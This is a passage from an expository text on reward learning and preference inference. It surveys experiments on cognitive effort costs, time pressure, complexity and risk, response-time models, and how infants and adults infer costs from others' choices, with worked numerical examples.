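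Later experiments have repeated the main result. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* (2019), 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* (2024), 46 of 50 people mostly avoided the task of judging which group had more items, and the average avoidance rate was 87%. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026) found that people also prefer easier decisions when they choose between gambles. However, pupils usually widen with effort, and their participants' pupils widened more during the decisions that were meant to be easy.

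These percentages do not measure the size of the effort cost. If one noisily rational person chose the easier deck 68% of the time, the log odds would be about 0.75, which is the effort cost multiplied by β. To separate the cost from β, the experimenter has to vary something with a known value, such as pay.

### Pricing a memory task

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, did this with a procedure called cognitive effort discounting. Participants did the *N*-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the one *N* places earlier. In the 1-back, she compares each letter with the one before it. In the 4-back, she has to remember the last four letters in order and update them with each new letter. Each level takes the same amount of time.

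The 25 younger and 25 older adults first practised every level they would be asked about. They then chose between repeating the 1-back for a small payment and repeating a harder level for $2. After each choice, the computer changed the payment for the 1-back, by 50 cents the first time and by half as much each time after that. Here is how six choices would go for someone who is indifferent at about $0.98:

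| Choice | Pay for the 1-back | Pay for the 4-back | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 2 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 3 | $0.75 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 4 | $0.875 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 5 | $0.938 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 6 | $0.969 | $2.00 | 4-back |

The last adjustment brings the payment to $0.984. She regards 98 cents for the 1-back as equal to $2 for the 4-back, so the extra effort costs her $2.00 − $0.98 = $1.02 each time she does the task. The equivalent payment for the 1-back averaged $0.98 among younger adults and $0.40 among older adults, for whom the extra effort therefore cost $1.60.

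The experimenters picked one of each person's choices at random and had the person do that task four more times for the stated pay. The pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on accuracy, so a person who expected to make mistakes in the 4-back had no financial reason to avoid it.

The value of the $2 offer fell steadily as N rose. After adjusting for accuracy and speed, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that each one-step increase in N lowered the offer's value by about 13% of the full payment for younger adults and 21% for older adults. The older adults' lower accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because they did about as well on the 3-back as younger adults did on the 4-back but still valued the offer less. Differences in income did not explain the result either, but Westbrook and colleagues say they cannot rule out that older adults cared less about the money.

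People of the same age also differed widely. Some took the harder task at every payment and others never did. People who said they enjoy demanding thought, on a questionnaire called the Need for Cognition Scale, tended to ask for less extra pay. Scores on the questionnaire accounted for about 10% of the variation.

Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot measure a preference for the harder task, because they never offered anyone a harder task for less money than an easier one. Someone who finds the 1-back so dull that she would give up 20 cents to do the 2-back instead would appear to have an effort cost of zero. The procedure also measures the cost of the harder task relative to the 1-back, not to doing nothing.

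### Which parts of the work cost the most

In the 4-back task, a person has to hold letters in memory, replace them as new ones arrive, and ignore letters that match in the wrong position. In *Wagers for work*, Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024) tried to estimate the effort cost of each of these demands separately.

Before each round of a task, 100 people online named a fair wage from 1 to 5 points. The computer then drew a random offer. If the offer was higher than the wage, the person did the task and received the offer. Otherwise, the person did an easy task for 1 point. Under this rule, people do best by naming the lowest wage they would accept, because asking for more never raises the offer and can make them miss one they would have taken. For example, someone who would accept 2.4 points but asks for 3 will miss an offer of 2.7.

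The average wage was 2.4 points for the 1-back and 2.8 for the 2-back. It was also 2.4 for a task in which people watched for the same letter three times in a row. By Master and colleagues' count, that task and the 2-back both require two items in memory, so the number of items alone cannot explain why people asked for more to do the 2-back. Master and colleagues fitted models that gave each mental operation its own cost, and calculated how much money people gave up by asking for higher wages to avoid it:

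| Mental operation | Average estimated cost | Money given up per round |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing items in memory | 0.62 | 0.87 cents |
| Resisting a match in the wrong position | 0.60 | 0.38 cents |
| Holding more items | 0.20 | 0.26 cents |

Resisting a false match was nearly as costly as replacing an item, but false matches were rarer, so people gave up less money to avoid them. A model in which only replacing items was costly best described about 78% of people. Key presses and errors had little effect on wages.

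The estimates depend on how the researchers divide each task, and the costs are hard to separate because several rise together between the 1-back and the 2-back. Only 100 of the 281 people who opened the experiment finished it. If those who most dislike this kind of work were more likely to leave, the estimates are too low. Even so, a reward learner that measured mental effort by how much a person has to remember would miss most of the cost.

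### The same effort on a different day

In the gym example from Skalse and Abate, the effort of exercising stays the same but weighs more as it comes closer. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, measured a similar change in students who chose between typing words backwards for a $20 voucher and typing nothing for a smaller one. The computer adjusted the smaller amount to find the point at which each person switched. The typing and both vouchers were set for the same time, either immediately, the next day or a month later.

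| Words to type backwards | Value of the $20 offer now | In a day | In a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $15.39 | $15.86 | $16.04 |
| 50 | $11.19 | $13.15 | $13.03 |
| 75 | $9.97 | $11.44 | $11.94 |
| 100 | $7.63 | $9.04 | $10.17 |

Typing 100 words therefore costs the average student $12.37 now, $10.96 tomorrow and $9.83 in a month. Suppose someone with these average values can either type the words for $20 or take $9 without typing. She plans to type if the offer is for next month, but takes the $9 if it is for now.

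These results fit only if effort loses weight faster than money does as both move further into the future. Suppose instead that she discounts both at the same rate. Let c be the cost of typing, x the smaller voucher, and D(t) the weight she gives to anything t days away. She is indifferent when D(t)·x = D(t)·(20 − c). D(t) cancels, so x would be the same on any date, whether she discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. Relative to money, the effort of typing 100 words has about 89% of its immediate weight when it is a day away and 79% when it is a month away.

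The same person therefore assigns different costs to the same effort, depending on when she has to do it. A learner that observes her plans will infer a smaller effort cost than one that observes what she does on the day. An assistant deciding whether to hold her to her plan needs a normative assumption about which of the two costs to use.

The difference came mostly from students who do not enjoy demanding thought. Among the third with the lowest Need for Cognition scores, the average value of the offer rose from $8.45 now to $11.17 in a month. Among the highest third, it rose only from $12.64 to $13.03.

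There are reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. Every student answered the questions about now first and those about a month ahead last, so practice or boredom could have affected the later answers. Johnson and Most also excluded 29 of the 101 students for very fast responses or inaccurate typing. But they cite an earlier experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that found a similar pattern. People who divided tasks between two weeks put more of them in the earlier week when both weeks were further off.

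### The cost of looking ahead

Finding out what a choice will lead to also takes effort. *Measuring the costs of planning* (Felso, Jain and Lieder, 2020) used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate this cost. The method starts with a range of possible costs and gives more weight to those that make a person's actions more likely. Because the researchers set the rewards themselves, they could use the method to learn about the planner rather than the rewards.

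*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method. A player moves a spider through a web in three steps, and each stop adds or subtracts game money. The amounts are hidden, but the player can pay $1 to reveal one before moving. The first stop is worth between −$4 and $4 and the last between −$48 and $48, so it is far more useful to look at the last stops.

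A player's clicks can be used to infer a cost. Suppose a simplified web has two routes, each ending in −$48, −$24, $24 or $48 with equal probability, and the amounts before the endings average zero. If the player reveals one ending, she can take that route when the amount is positive and the other route when it is negative. This is worth (24 + 48)/4 = $18 on average, or $17 after the fee. If she moves without looking, and is not just choosing at random, looking must have a further cost to her of more than $17. In Felso's model, part of that cost increases with each step ahead. If that were the only part, it would have to exceed $5.67 per step for an ending three steps ahead.

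In this model, such a player values a dollar at the third step as much as a dollar at the first, and she misses the large prizes because she doesn't look for them. Her choices can look like present bias, a tendency to give too little weight to later consequences. The two explanations predict different behaviour if someone reveals the last stops for free. A player who dislikes looking ahead will then go for the $48, while one who cares little about later rewards may still choose the better first step. Felso, Jain and Lieder concluded only that a higher cost of considering future outcomes "may be associated with" present bias and acting without planning, and left the causal test to future work.

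Clicks can have other costs. The last stops also require the longest mouse movements, so a player who avoids them may be saving hand movements. Felso included mouse distance in a model with five kinds of cost, which best fitted the choices of 122 people when a single model was used for everyone. When the model could differ from person to person, the one whose only cost was mouse distance best described the largest share of people, about 19%. In a further experiment that deliberately changed the costs of planning, Felso could reliably recover the cost of looking further ahead for around 70% of people. But the estimated costs did not predict questionnaire answers on subjects such as planning habits and life satisfaction. Felso's method can measure reluctance to look ahead in the game, but Felso has not yet shown that the same reluctance affects decisions elsewhere.

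### Effort that people want

People sometimes prefer activities that take more mental effort. In *Subjective (dis)utility of effort*, Ackerman, Tatel and Lyndgaard (2020) asked 77 students what hourly pay they would want for doing each of 125 mental and physical activities for four hours. On average, the students preferred activities that demand moderate mental effort to those that demand very little or a great deal. Physical effort may simply become more unpleasant as it increases. Ackerman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues in which people disliked squeezing a handgrip more the harder they had to squeeze. However, that experiment used one action at different strengths, while the 125 activities also differ in how interesting they are, and the students only imagined doing them.

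Skill also affects how people choose between easier and harder tasks. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* (2024) tested choices between two fairly similar levels of difficulty, taking each person's skill into account. On a visual task and a task of intercepting a moving target, people were roughly indifferent overall, though some preferred the harder level and others the easier one. *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* (2025) therefore models some people as preferring the tasks they do best and others as preferring the tasks they do worst, because those are more challenging.

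These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Kool and colleagues, who found no strong effort-seekers once they varied the colours and positions. Switching between two arbitrary rules offers little to master, while intercepting a target is more like a game. The difficulty levels in the later experiments were also closer together, so choosing the easier option saved less effort.

Effort can also make people value the result more once they have finished. Johnson and Most cite work by Norton, Mochon and Ariely on the "IKEA effect", named after the furniture that buyers assemble themselves. Effort will seem to reduce an outcome's value if a learner relies on choices made before the work, but may seem to increase it if the learner relies on ratings made afterwards.

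Avoided effort can also affect ratings. Gheza, Kool and Pourtois (2023), in *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort*, had people pick one of four doors for a chance to win a few cents. If they lost, they had to do mental arithmetic to earn the money. A cue showed in advance whether the arithmetic would be easy or hard. People rated a win more positively when it spared them the hard arithmetic, although the prize was the same. A reward model fitted to these ratings without a term for the arithmetic would assign the same few cents a higher value on some trials than on others.

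The relief was smaller for people who enjoy demanding thought. Gheza and colleagues leave open whether such people find effort less costly or find it just as costly but also rewarding. Choices between doing a task and skipping it show only the cost minus the reward. If a task costs one person 5 points in effort and gives her 2 points of enjoyment, she will choose as if it cost her 3. But a tool that removed the effort and kept the enjoyment would be worth 5 points to her, and only 3 to someone who gets no enjoyment from the task and whose effort cost is 3.

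### Why there is no constant to subtract

Westbrook and colleagues found that the cost of effort for the same work rose with the payment, so a designer can't measure it once and subtract that amount from every choice. People valued doing the 3-back for $1 as much as doing the 1-back for $0.60, so the extra effort cost them $0.40. When the 3-back paid $5, the equivalent payment for the 1-back was $3.07, so the extra effort cost $1.93. A learner that subtracted only $0.40 from the $5 offer would predict that people switch to the 1-back when it pays more than $4.60, but they switched at $3.07.

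In both cases the effort reduced the payment's value by about 40%. A fixed cost could still produce this pattern if people valued money by its logarithm, because ln 1 − ln 0.60 = 0.51 and ln 5 − ln 3.07 = 0.49. The learner would then have to account for how people value small sums to infer their effort cost. Westbrook and colleagues say they have far too little data to choose a formula.

The cost of effort may also depend on what else a person has to do. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, suggest that people may save mental effort for later. In their model, the brain draws on a limited store of fuel that refills during rest, and a person who avoids a hard problem now may be keeping some in reserve. Effort would then need no separate term in the reward function, because its apparent cost would come from the later rewards it puts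 at risk. That cost would change with the fuel left and the work ahead, so a learner that recorded it as a fixed dislike would wrongly predict what the person does on a free afternoon. Master and colleagues saw no sign that costs rose during their experiment, but it lasted only about 37 minutes, and Christie and Schrater's model describes changes over roughly 20 minutes to several hours.

A designer may not be able to measure how much each person dislikes effort in general and then scale the cost to the task. Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023), in *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, compared demand selection, effort discounting and a set of reasoning problems that tempt people into quick wrong answers, in six studies with 663 people. No two of these measures had a correlation as high as 0.1. The reasoning problems may be a poor measure of effort, because the people who did well on them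 found them less demanding. But demand selection and effort discounting are both meant to measure how much people avoid mental work, and their correlation was only 0.06.

The correlation between the two tasks is too low for noisy measurement to explain. When people repeated the tasks weeks later or in further sessions, their scores correlated at about 0.54 for demand selection and 0.80 for effort discounting. If both tasks measured the same trait, scores on the two could still correlate at about √(0.54 × 0.80) = 0.66. The repeat tests were small, with 39 and 27 people, but the observed correlation is far below 0.66.

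The two tasks also relate differently to ability. People with better working memory tended to ask for less extra pay in the discounting task, whereas in the 2019 study of 811 people, those with higher IQs avoided the harder option more. A questionnaire is not a good substitute for either task. Across the studies by Mækelæ and colleagues, scores on the Need for Cognition questionnaire correlated at 0.17 with effort discounting, accounting for about 3% of the variation, compared with 10% in Westbrook and colleagues' smaller sample. A designer who needs to know how much someone minds the effort of an errand would do better to vary the pay for that errand, at realistic stakes and on the day the person has to do it.

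## Experiments on choices made in a hurry or under complexity

People can also save effort on choosing itself. Someone who is late or faces a confusing set of options may compare her options less carefully. She may want something different at that moment, in which case a learner needs a separate reward for hurried moments. Or she may want the same thing but pick it less reliably, in which case the learner should keep the old reward and give the hurried choices less weight.

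Suppose the person in the café example has little time to think, and her β falls from 1 to 0.5. She still values the coffees at 5 and 9 and loses 1 point per block, but she now goes to B on 27 mornings in 100 instead of 12. A learner that knows what the coffees are worth to her but keeps β at 1 will mistake the effect of haste for a weaker dislike of walking, and conclude that she loses only 0.83 points per block.

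### Two seconds to choose a gamble

Researchers who study risk face the same problem. If people pick the riskier of two gambles 40% of the time without time pressure and 45% of the time in a hurry, they may have become more willing to take risks, or they may be making more mistakes, which moves any share towards 50%. *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) tested these explanations against a third, that hurried people switch to a simpler rule.

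In their first experiment, 43 current and former students chose between the gambles in 120 pairs twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with 2 seconds. The share of riskier choices rose from 36% to 40% under time pressure. The researchers modelled the value of a gamble as

U = average payoff + k × standard deviation

and the probability of choosing gamble y over gamble x as Φ([U(y) − U(x)]/θ). Here k is the person's attitude to risk, which is negative for cautious people, θ is the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability.

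Choices between a single pair of gambles cannot show whether k or θ has changed. A rise of about 41% in θ would raise the share from 36% to 40% with no change in attitude. With many pairs, the two can be separated because bolder people would choose the riskier gamble more often in every pair, while noisier people would choose it more often when it is a bad deal and less often when it is a very good one. The students' choices fit the noisier pattern. The estimate of k averaged −0.39 and hardly changed under time pressure, while θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32.

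The second experiment gave 60 students individual time limits based on their speed in practice, with an average of 4.1 seconds. Riskier choices rose from 34% to 38%, again with more noise and no clear change in k. Some pairs contained a gamble that was worse whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, students chose it 3.3% of the time without time pressure and 9.7% with it. When it was the safer one, the figures were 16.8% and 22.5%. The increase in both cases is good evidence for the noise explanation because it doesn't depend on the formula for U.

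Some students seemed to switch to simpler rules, such as comparing only the worst outcome of each gamble. The estimated probability that a student used such a rule rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second, though the second rise was not statistically clear. The most common rule, comparing worst outcomes, usually favours the safer gamble, so it is a poor explanation for extra risk-taking. Choices were still noisier under time pressure when the model allowed for simple rules.

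These deadlines limited only the time to decide. Someone who is late for work also has less time to walk, so the six extra blocks to B are worse for her that morning. A learner that treated everything she does in a hurry as noise would miss this change in her path cost.

### Who meets the deadline

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that haste makes people more generous. Their participants played an anonymous game in groups of four, where each could contribute money to a common project. Those who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait, which fitted the researchers' theory that people cooperate by habit.

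The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 separate replications that the laboratories had registered in advance. When the analysis included only people who obeyed the time limits, as the original study's had, the hurried group contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the other group. The difference in the original study was 15.31 points. When the analysis included everyone, time pressure had "little or no effect" (Medical Xpress, 2017). The report concluded that the results were consistent with selection bias and no causal effect.

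Selection alone can produce such a gap. Suppose half of the participants are fast readers who give 60% of their money, and half are slow readers who give 40%, however long they have. Only the fast readers meet the deadline, so the compliant participants in the hurried group give 60% on average. Everyone in the other group manages to wait, so that group averages 50%, 10 points lower.

*Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* also found that people differ in how well they cope with time pressure, so those who succeed are a selected group. A learner that discards late answers can therefore change whose preferences it learns.

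### Risk preferences in tasks without risk

Complicated options may distort choices even when there is no deadline. People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning money and undervalue a large one, and they do the reverse with losses. They also tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Prospect theory treats these patterns as responses to risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests whether they come instead from the difficulty of working out what an option is worth.

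Participants saw sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The mirror has no risk, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each set of boxes and a list of sure amounts. They overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. The pattern of reversals between small and large chances, and between gains and losses, was 97% as strong in the mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one task tended to show them in the other (correlation 0.62).

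If someone values the mirror at $18, a learner might infer that they dislike risk. An assistant with that reward would then sell a guaranteed $22.50 for $19.

Making the arithmetic easier, for example by using four boxes instead of 100, had little effect. Oprea therefore suggests that people are avoiding the mental work of setting up the problem. Their apparent attitude to risk would then be partly an effort cost. In a group of students with five times the usual stakes, the patterns in the mirrors were weaker relative to those in the lotteries, 82% as strong for the reversals and 54% as strong for losses.

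Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in a published comment that the experiment confused participants. Three quarters of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount.

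Careless answers alone can produce the pattern. Suppose the list of sure amounts runs from $0 to $25, and a fifth of people pick a row at random while everyone else answers correctly. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. A learner that used these averages would infer a preference for long shots that nobody has.

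In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea points out that the result for people who made no mistakes depends on using medians. Their mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, and their errors on mirrors still predicted their valuations of lotteries. He also argues that the questions were meant to train people, who could keep guessing until they were right. On the mirror questions that tested for confusion with lotteries, the error rate fell by more than half during training.

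The averages don't rule out careless answering, because in the example above they are wrong while the median is right. Oprea regards low effort as part of what complexity does to people, whereas his critics call it measurement error. On either view, a reward learner would be mistaken to record its effects as a liking for risk. The more important disagreement is over how much of people's ordinary behaviour towards risk arises this way.

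*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence so far on that question, from more than 4,000 people. In the simplest tasks, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, or between the same sure amount and a riskless payment written as a calculation, such as 0.8 × $30. The second option's expected value was $1 more than the sure amount in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so someone who always picked the larger expected amount would choose the sure amount 50% of the time.

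| How people did the tasks | Chose the sure amount over a gamble | Chose it over a riskless sum |
|---|---|---|
| No check before choosing | 76% | 64% |
| Wrote down what each option paid before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Saw a reminder that the sums involved no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Tasks closer to Oprea's design | 78% | 60% |
| The same design with a reminder | 76% | 53% |

Apparent caution in the riskless tasks mostly disappeared once people understood that there was no risk, but caution about real gambles stayed the same. People chose the sure amount 71% of the time when they wrongly wrote that a riskless task involved risk, and 53% of the time when they did not. These results count against the idea that most caution about gambles is a mistake. They do not prove that the caution is a terminal preference, because people who described the riskless options correctly still sometimes chose the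 smaller payment. Bernheim and colleagues studied caution over small sums and one related pattern, not the full set of patterns in Oprea's experiment.

A designer who discarded low-confidence choices to filter out mistakes would also discard many sound decisions to take a risk. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the choices between gambles, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Only 22% had a top-rated reason that implied the person could have decided better.

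### How long the choice takes

A learner can separate haste from a weak preference if it also knows how long each choice took and has a model of how people decide. The usual choice is the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978. A person comparing two options gathers noisy evidence about which is better:

1. The evidence starts at 0 and moves up and down at random.
2. On average, it moves towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in value between the two.
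3. The person chooses the better option if the evidence reaches a threshold a, and the worse one if it reaches −a.

A hurried person sets a lower threshold, so she decides sooner and makes more mistakes. With one unit of noise, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives these formulas:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

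The first formula is the noisily rational rule for two options with β = 2a, so in this model β measures how much evidence the person waits for. The term tanh(av) equals the share of choices that go to the better option minus the share that go to the other. Suppose v = 1 throughout, and haste lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.4:

| | Unhurried, a = 1 | Hurried, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the better option | 88% | 69% |
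| Log odds of the better option, 2av | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Difference between the two shares, tanh(av) | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Difference in shares ÷ mean time, v/a | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Log odds × (v/a), which is 2v² | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A learner that uses only choices will infer that the preference strength has fallen from 2.0 to 0.8, a 60% drop, even though the preference hasn't changed. If the learner multiplies the log odds by the ratio v/a, the threshold a cancels, leaving 2v². This equals 2 in both columns, so v = 1.

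The rate v is the net difference between whole options, which in the café case includes the walk, so response times alone cannot show whether the coffee or the distance decided her choice. The learner still has to vary B's distance, but it can use response times to keep haste from distorting the result. Suppose it sees her at leisure when B is six blocks farther than A, with log odds of choosing B of −2, and in a hurry when B is two blocks farther, with β = 0.4 and log odds of 0.8. A straight line through these points crosses zero at 3.1 extra blocks, but her true switch point is 4. Correcting each point for her threshold gives 4.

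The model measures v relative to the noise, so if a noisy room quadrupled the variance of the evidence, the same calculation would give v = 0.5. The learner would again mistake poorer thinking for a weaker preference.

### Inferring preferences from fast and slow choices

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) ask what response times can reveal without that assumption. Choices alone can mislead even about which option a person prefers on average. Suppose someone prefers A by 1 point on six mornings in ten, and B by 5 points on the other four. She chooses A more often, but B is better by an average of 1.4 points over the ten mornings.

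If people choose faster when the difference in value is larger, her trips to B will follow quick decisions and her trips to A will follow slow ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a condition under which a person must prefer x to y on average. At every moment after the question appears, she must have already chosen x in at least as large a share of all trials as y. The reasoning is short:

1. The choices she makes before any given moment are those where the difference in value was above a certain size.
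2. If x is ahead at every moment, then differences above any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y.
3. The average difference therefore favours x.

In the example, B leads by 40% to 0% after the quick decisions, but A leads by 60% to 40% at the end. Neither option leads throughout, so the condition identifies no preference, which is better than recording a false preference for A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the standard models in economics and psychology always satisfy the condition for one of the options. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared.

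Response times are most useful when a preference is strong. With a = 1, a person for whom v = 3 chooses the better option 99.8% of the time, and one for whom v = 4 does so 99.97% of the time. A learner would need thousands of choices to tell them apart. But their mean decision times are 0.33 and 0.25, a difference the learner could detect from far fewer choices.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses decision times in a program that chooses which pair of options to ask about next. For each pair, the program divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits these ratios to the options' features. In simulations based on three real datasets, it misidentified a person's favourite option significantly less often than when it used choices alone. For weak preferences, decision times added little but did not worsen the results.

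The method estimates v/a, which is enough to rank options if the person keeps the same threshold but is misleading when hurried and unhurried choices are combined. In the table above, the hurried preference would appear 2.5 times as strong as the unhurried one, whereas a learner using only choices would make it appear weaker. If someone chooses coffee in a rush and dinner at leisure, the two methods can make opposite mistakes about which matters more to her.

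Other researchers have extended the approach to other models and kinds of data. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) covers the drift-diffusion model and several alternatives, and applies the framework to choices between earlier and later payments. Including response times there gave accurate predictions and changed the estimates of economically important quantities. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the drift-diffusion model to learn rewards, but assumes that everyone has the same reward function apart from differences recorded in the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences when training reward models.

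Response times can also help when a dataset mixes people who disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A with v = 1 and the other 20% prefer answer B with v = 10, all with a threshold of 1. A gets about 70% of the votes, but the average of v is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which favours B. The votes don't show how strongly the minority feels, but the response times do, because the minority takes about 0.1 units of time to decide and the majority takes about 0.76. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate this average. Using the average to choose an answer requires the normative assumptions that one person's v is comparable with another's and that a strong preference should count for more.

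### When a slow answer is not a close call

A person may also answer slowly because she is still reading, has misunderstood the question or is looking at her phone. The formulas apply only to the time she spends deciding. The 2024 bandit paper subtracts a fixed time for reading and reports that not knowing this time made a negligible difference to finding the best option. Estimates of how strong a preference is are more sensitive to it. If the learner fails to subtract half a unit of reading time in the earlier example, it will estimate v as 0.78 for the unhurried person and 0.48 for the hurried one, so haste will again look like a weaker preference.

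A single interruption can cause a larger error. Suppose the unhurried person makes 20 choices and a phone call adds 60 units of time to one of them. Her mean time rises from 0.76 to 3.76, and the estimate of v falls from 1 to 0.45. The learner could drop very long times, but if some people are interrupted more than others, this would create the same selection problem as in the cooperation experiments.

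Practice and confusion also affect response times. In Olschewski and Rieskamp's second experiment, the median time for choices with no real time pressure fell from 5.1 seconds in early blocks to 3.7 seconds in late ones. A learner that treated faster choices as evidence of stronger preferences would infer that the students' preferences grew stronger during the hour. Bernheim and colleagues found that people took longer to describe riskless options when they misunderstood what the options paid, averaging 89.7 seconds for wrong descriptions and 69.3 seconds for correct ones.

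Asking the same question again can help distinguish these cases. If a person values the two options nearly equally, she should tend to answer slowly each time and switch between them. If a phone call delayed her first answer, she will probably answer faster the second time and make the same choice.

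## Experiments in which children, adults and robots infer costs from behaviour

Anyone who watches another person choose has the same problem as a reward learner. A friend who turns down dinner across town may dislike the restaurant, or may just not want to take the bus. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people solve this problem by assuming that others choose whatever brings the most reward after costs, then working out which rewards and costs would explain the choice. The theory describes how people think others decide, so it could be correct even if nobody decides that way.

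### Working backwards from a choice

In the simplest version, the utility of a plan is the reward of its outcome minus the cost of the actions that lead there:

U = R − C

The observer assumes that people are noisily rational about U and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R, C | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, C) · P(R, C)

The last term is what the observer believed about the person's rewards and costs before seeing them act. The term before it is the chance that someone with those rewards and costs would act this way. Multiplying the two terms and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives what the observer should believe afterwards.

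Suppose a neighbour sees the woman from the café example heading to A one morning, when B is six blocks farther. He thinks B's coffee might be worth either 4 points more or 2 points less to her than A's, and each block might cost her either 1 point or nothing. He initially considers the four combinations equally likely and assumes β = 1.

| B's coffee compared with A's | Cost per block | Chance that she goes to A | Probability after she goes to A | Probability if she goes to B instead |
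|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points worse | 0 | 88% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| 4 points better | 0 | 2% | 0.6% | 80.4% |
| 2 points worse | 1 | 99.97% | 36.0% | 0.03% |
| 4 points better (the truth) | 1 | 88% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

After seeing her go to A, the neighbour thinks there is a 32% chance that she prefers B's coffee, down from 50%, and a 68% chance that walking costs her something, up from 50%.

His conclusion depends heavily on his earlier beliefs about walking. If he had been certain that she loses no points by walking, like the learner with no term for walking, he would now be 98% sure that she prefers A's coffee. If he had been 90% sure that she loses a point per block, he would still give B's coffee a 45% chance of being her favourite. He would rightly have learned very little about coffee, because the walk explains her choice well enough.

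A walk to B would be much stronger evidence. The neighbour who began 90% sure that walking costs her something would become 94% sure that she prefers B's coffee. Liu, Ullman and colleagues make the same point in *What's worth the effort*, using a person who walks to a coffee shop 10 feet, one mile or five miles away. Her desire for coffee must be strong enough to justify the trip, so the longest walk sets the highest minimum for how much she wants it. Refusing a walk sets an upper limit instead, which is lowest for the shortest walk. Someone who won't cross the room for a coffee doesn't much want one, though someone who won't walk five miles may still love coffee.

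As the proofs about rational demonstrators showed, the same behaviour would fit a person who enjoys the walk and dislikes the coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that observers start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. Observers bring this assumption to the data, and it would mislead them about Vonnegut, who went out to buy envelopes because he enjoyed the trip.

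### What infants expect

Psychologists can study these inferences before children can talk, because infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, showed 20 infants a cartoon ball with eyes that jumped over barriers to reach a cone. The ball jumped only as high as each barrier required. A much lower barrier then appeared, and the ball made either a low jump or a high one like those before. The infants seemed to expect the ball to save effort, since they looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and the low one for 11.4, even though only the low jump was new to them.

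A reward learner also has to use effort to infer value. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants do this in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, which reports three experiments with 80 infants. A central character jumped a low wall to reach one target but refused to jump a medium wall for it, and jumped a medium wall to reach a second target but refused a high one. The character approached each target equally often, so a learner that only counted choices would infer no preference. But the walls the character jumped set a lower limit on each target's value and the walls it refused set an upper limit, much as the adjusted payments do in the memory-task experiments, so the second target must be worth more.

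The walls then disappeared, and the character chose between the two targets, which were equally far away. The second experiment replaced the walls with ramps of equal length but different steepness, and the third used gaps of different widths.

| What the character had to overcome | Infants | Time looking when it chose the target it had worked less for | Time looking when it chose the target it had worked harder for |
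|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

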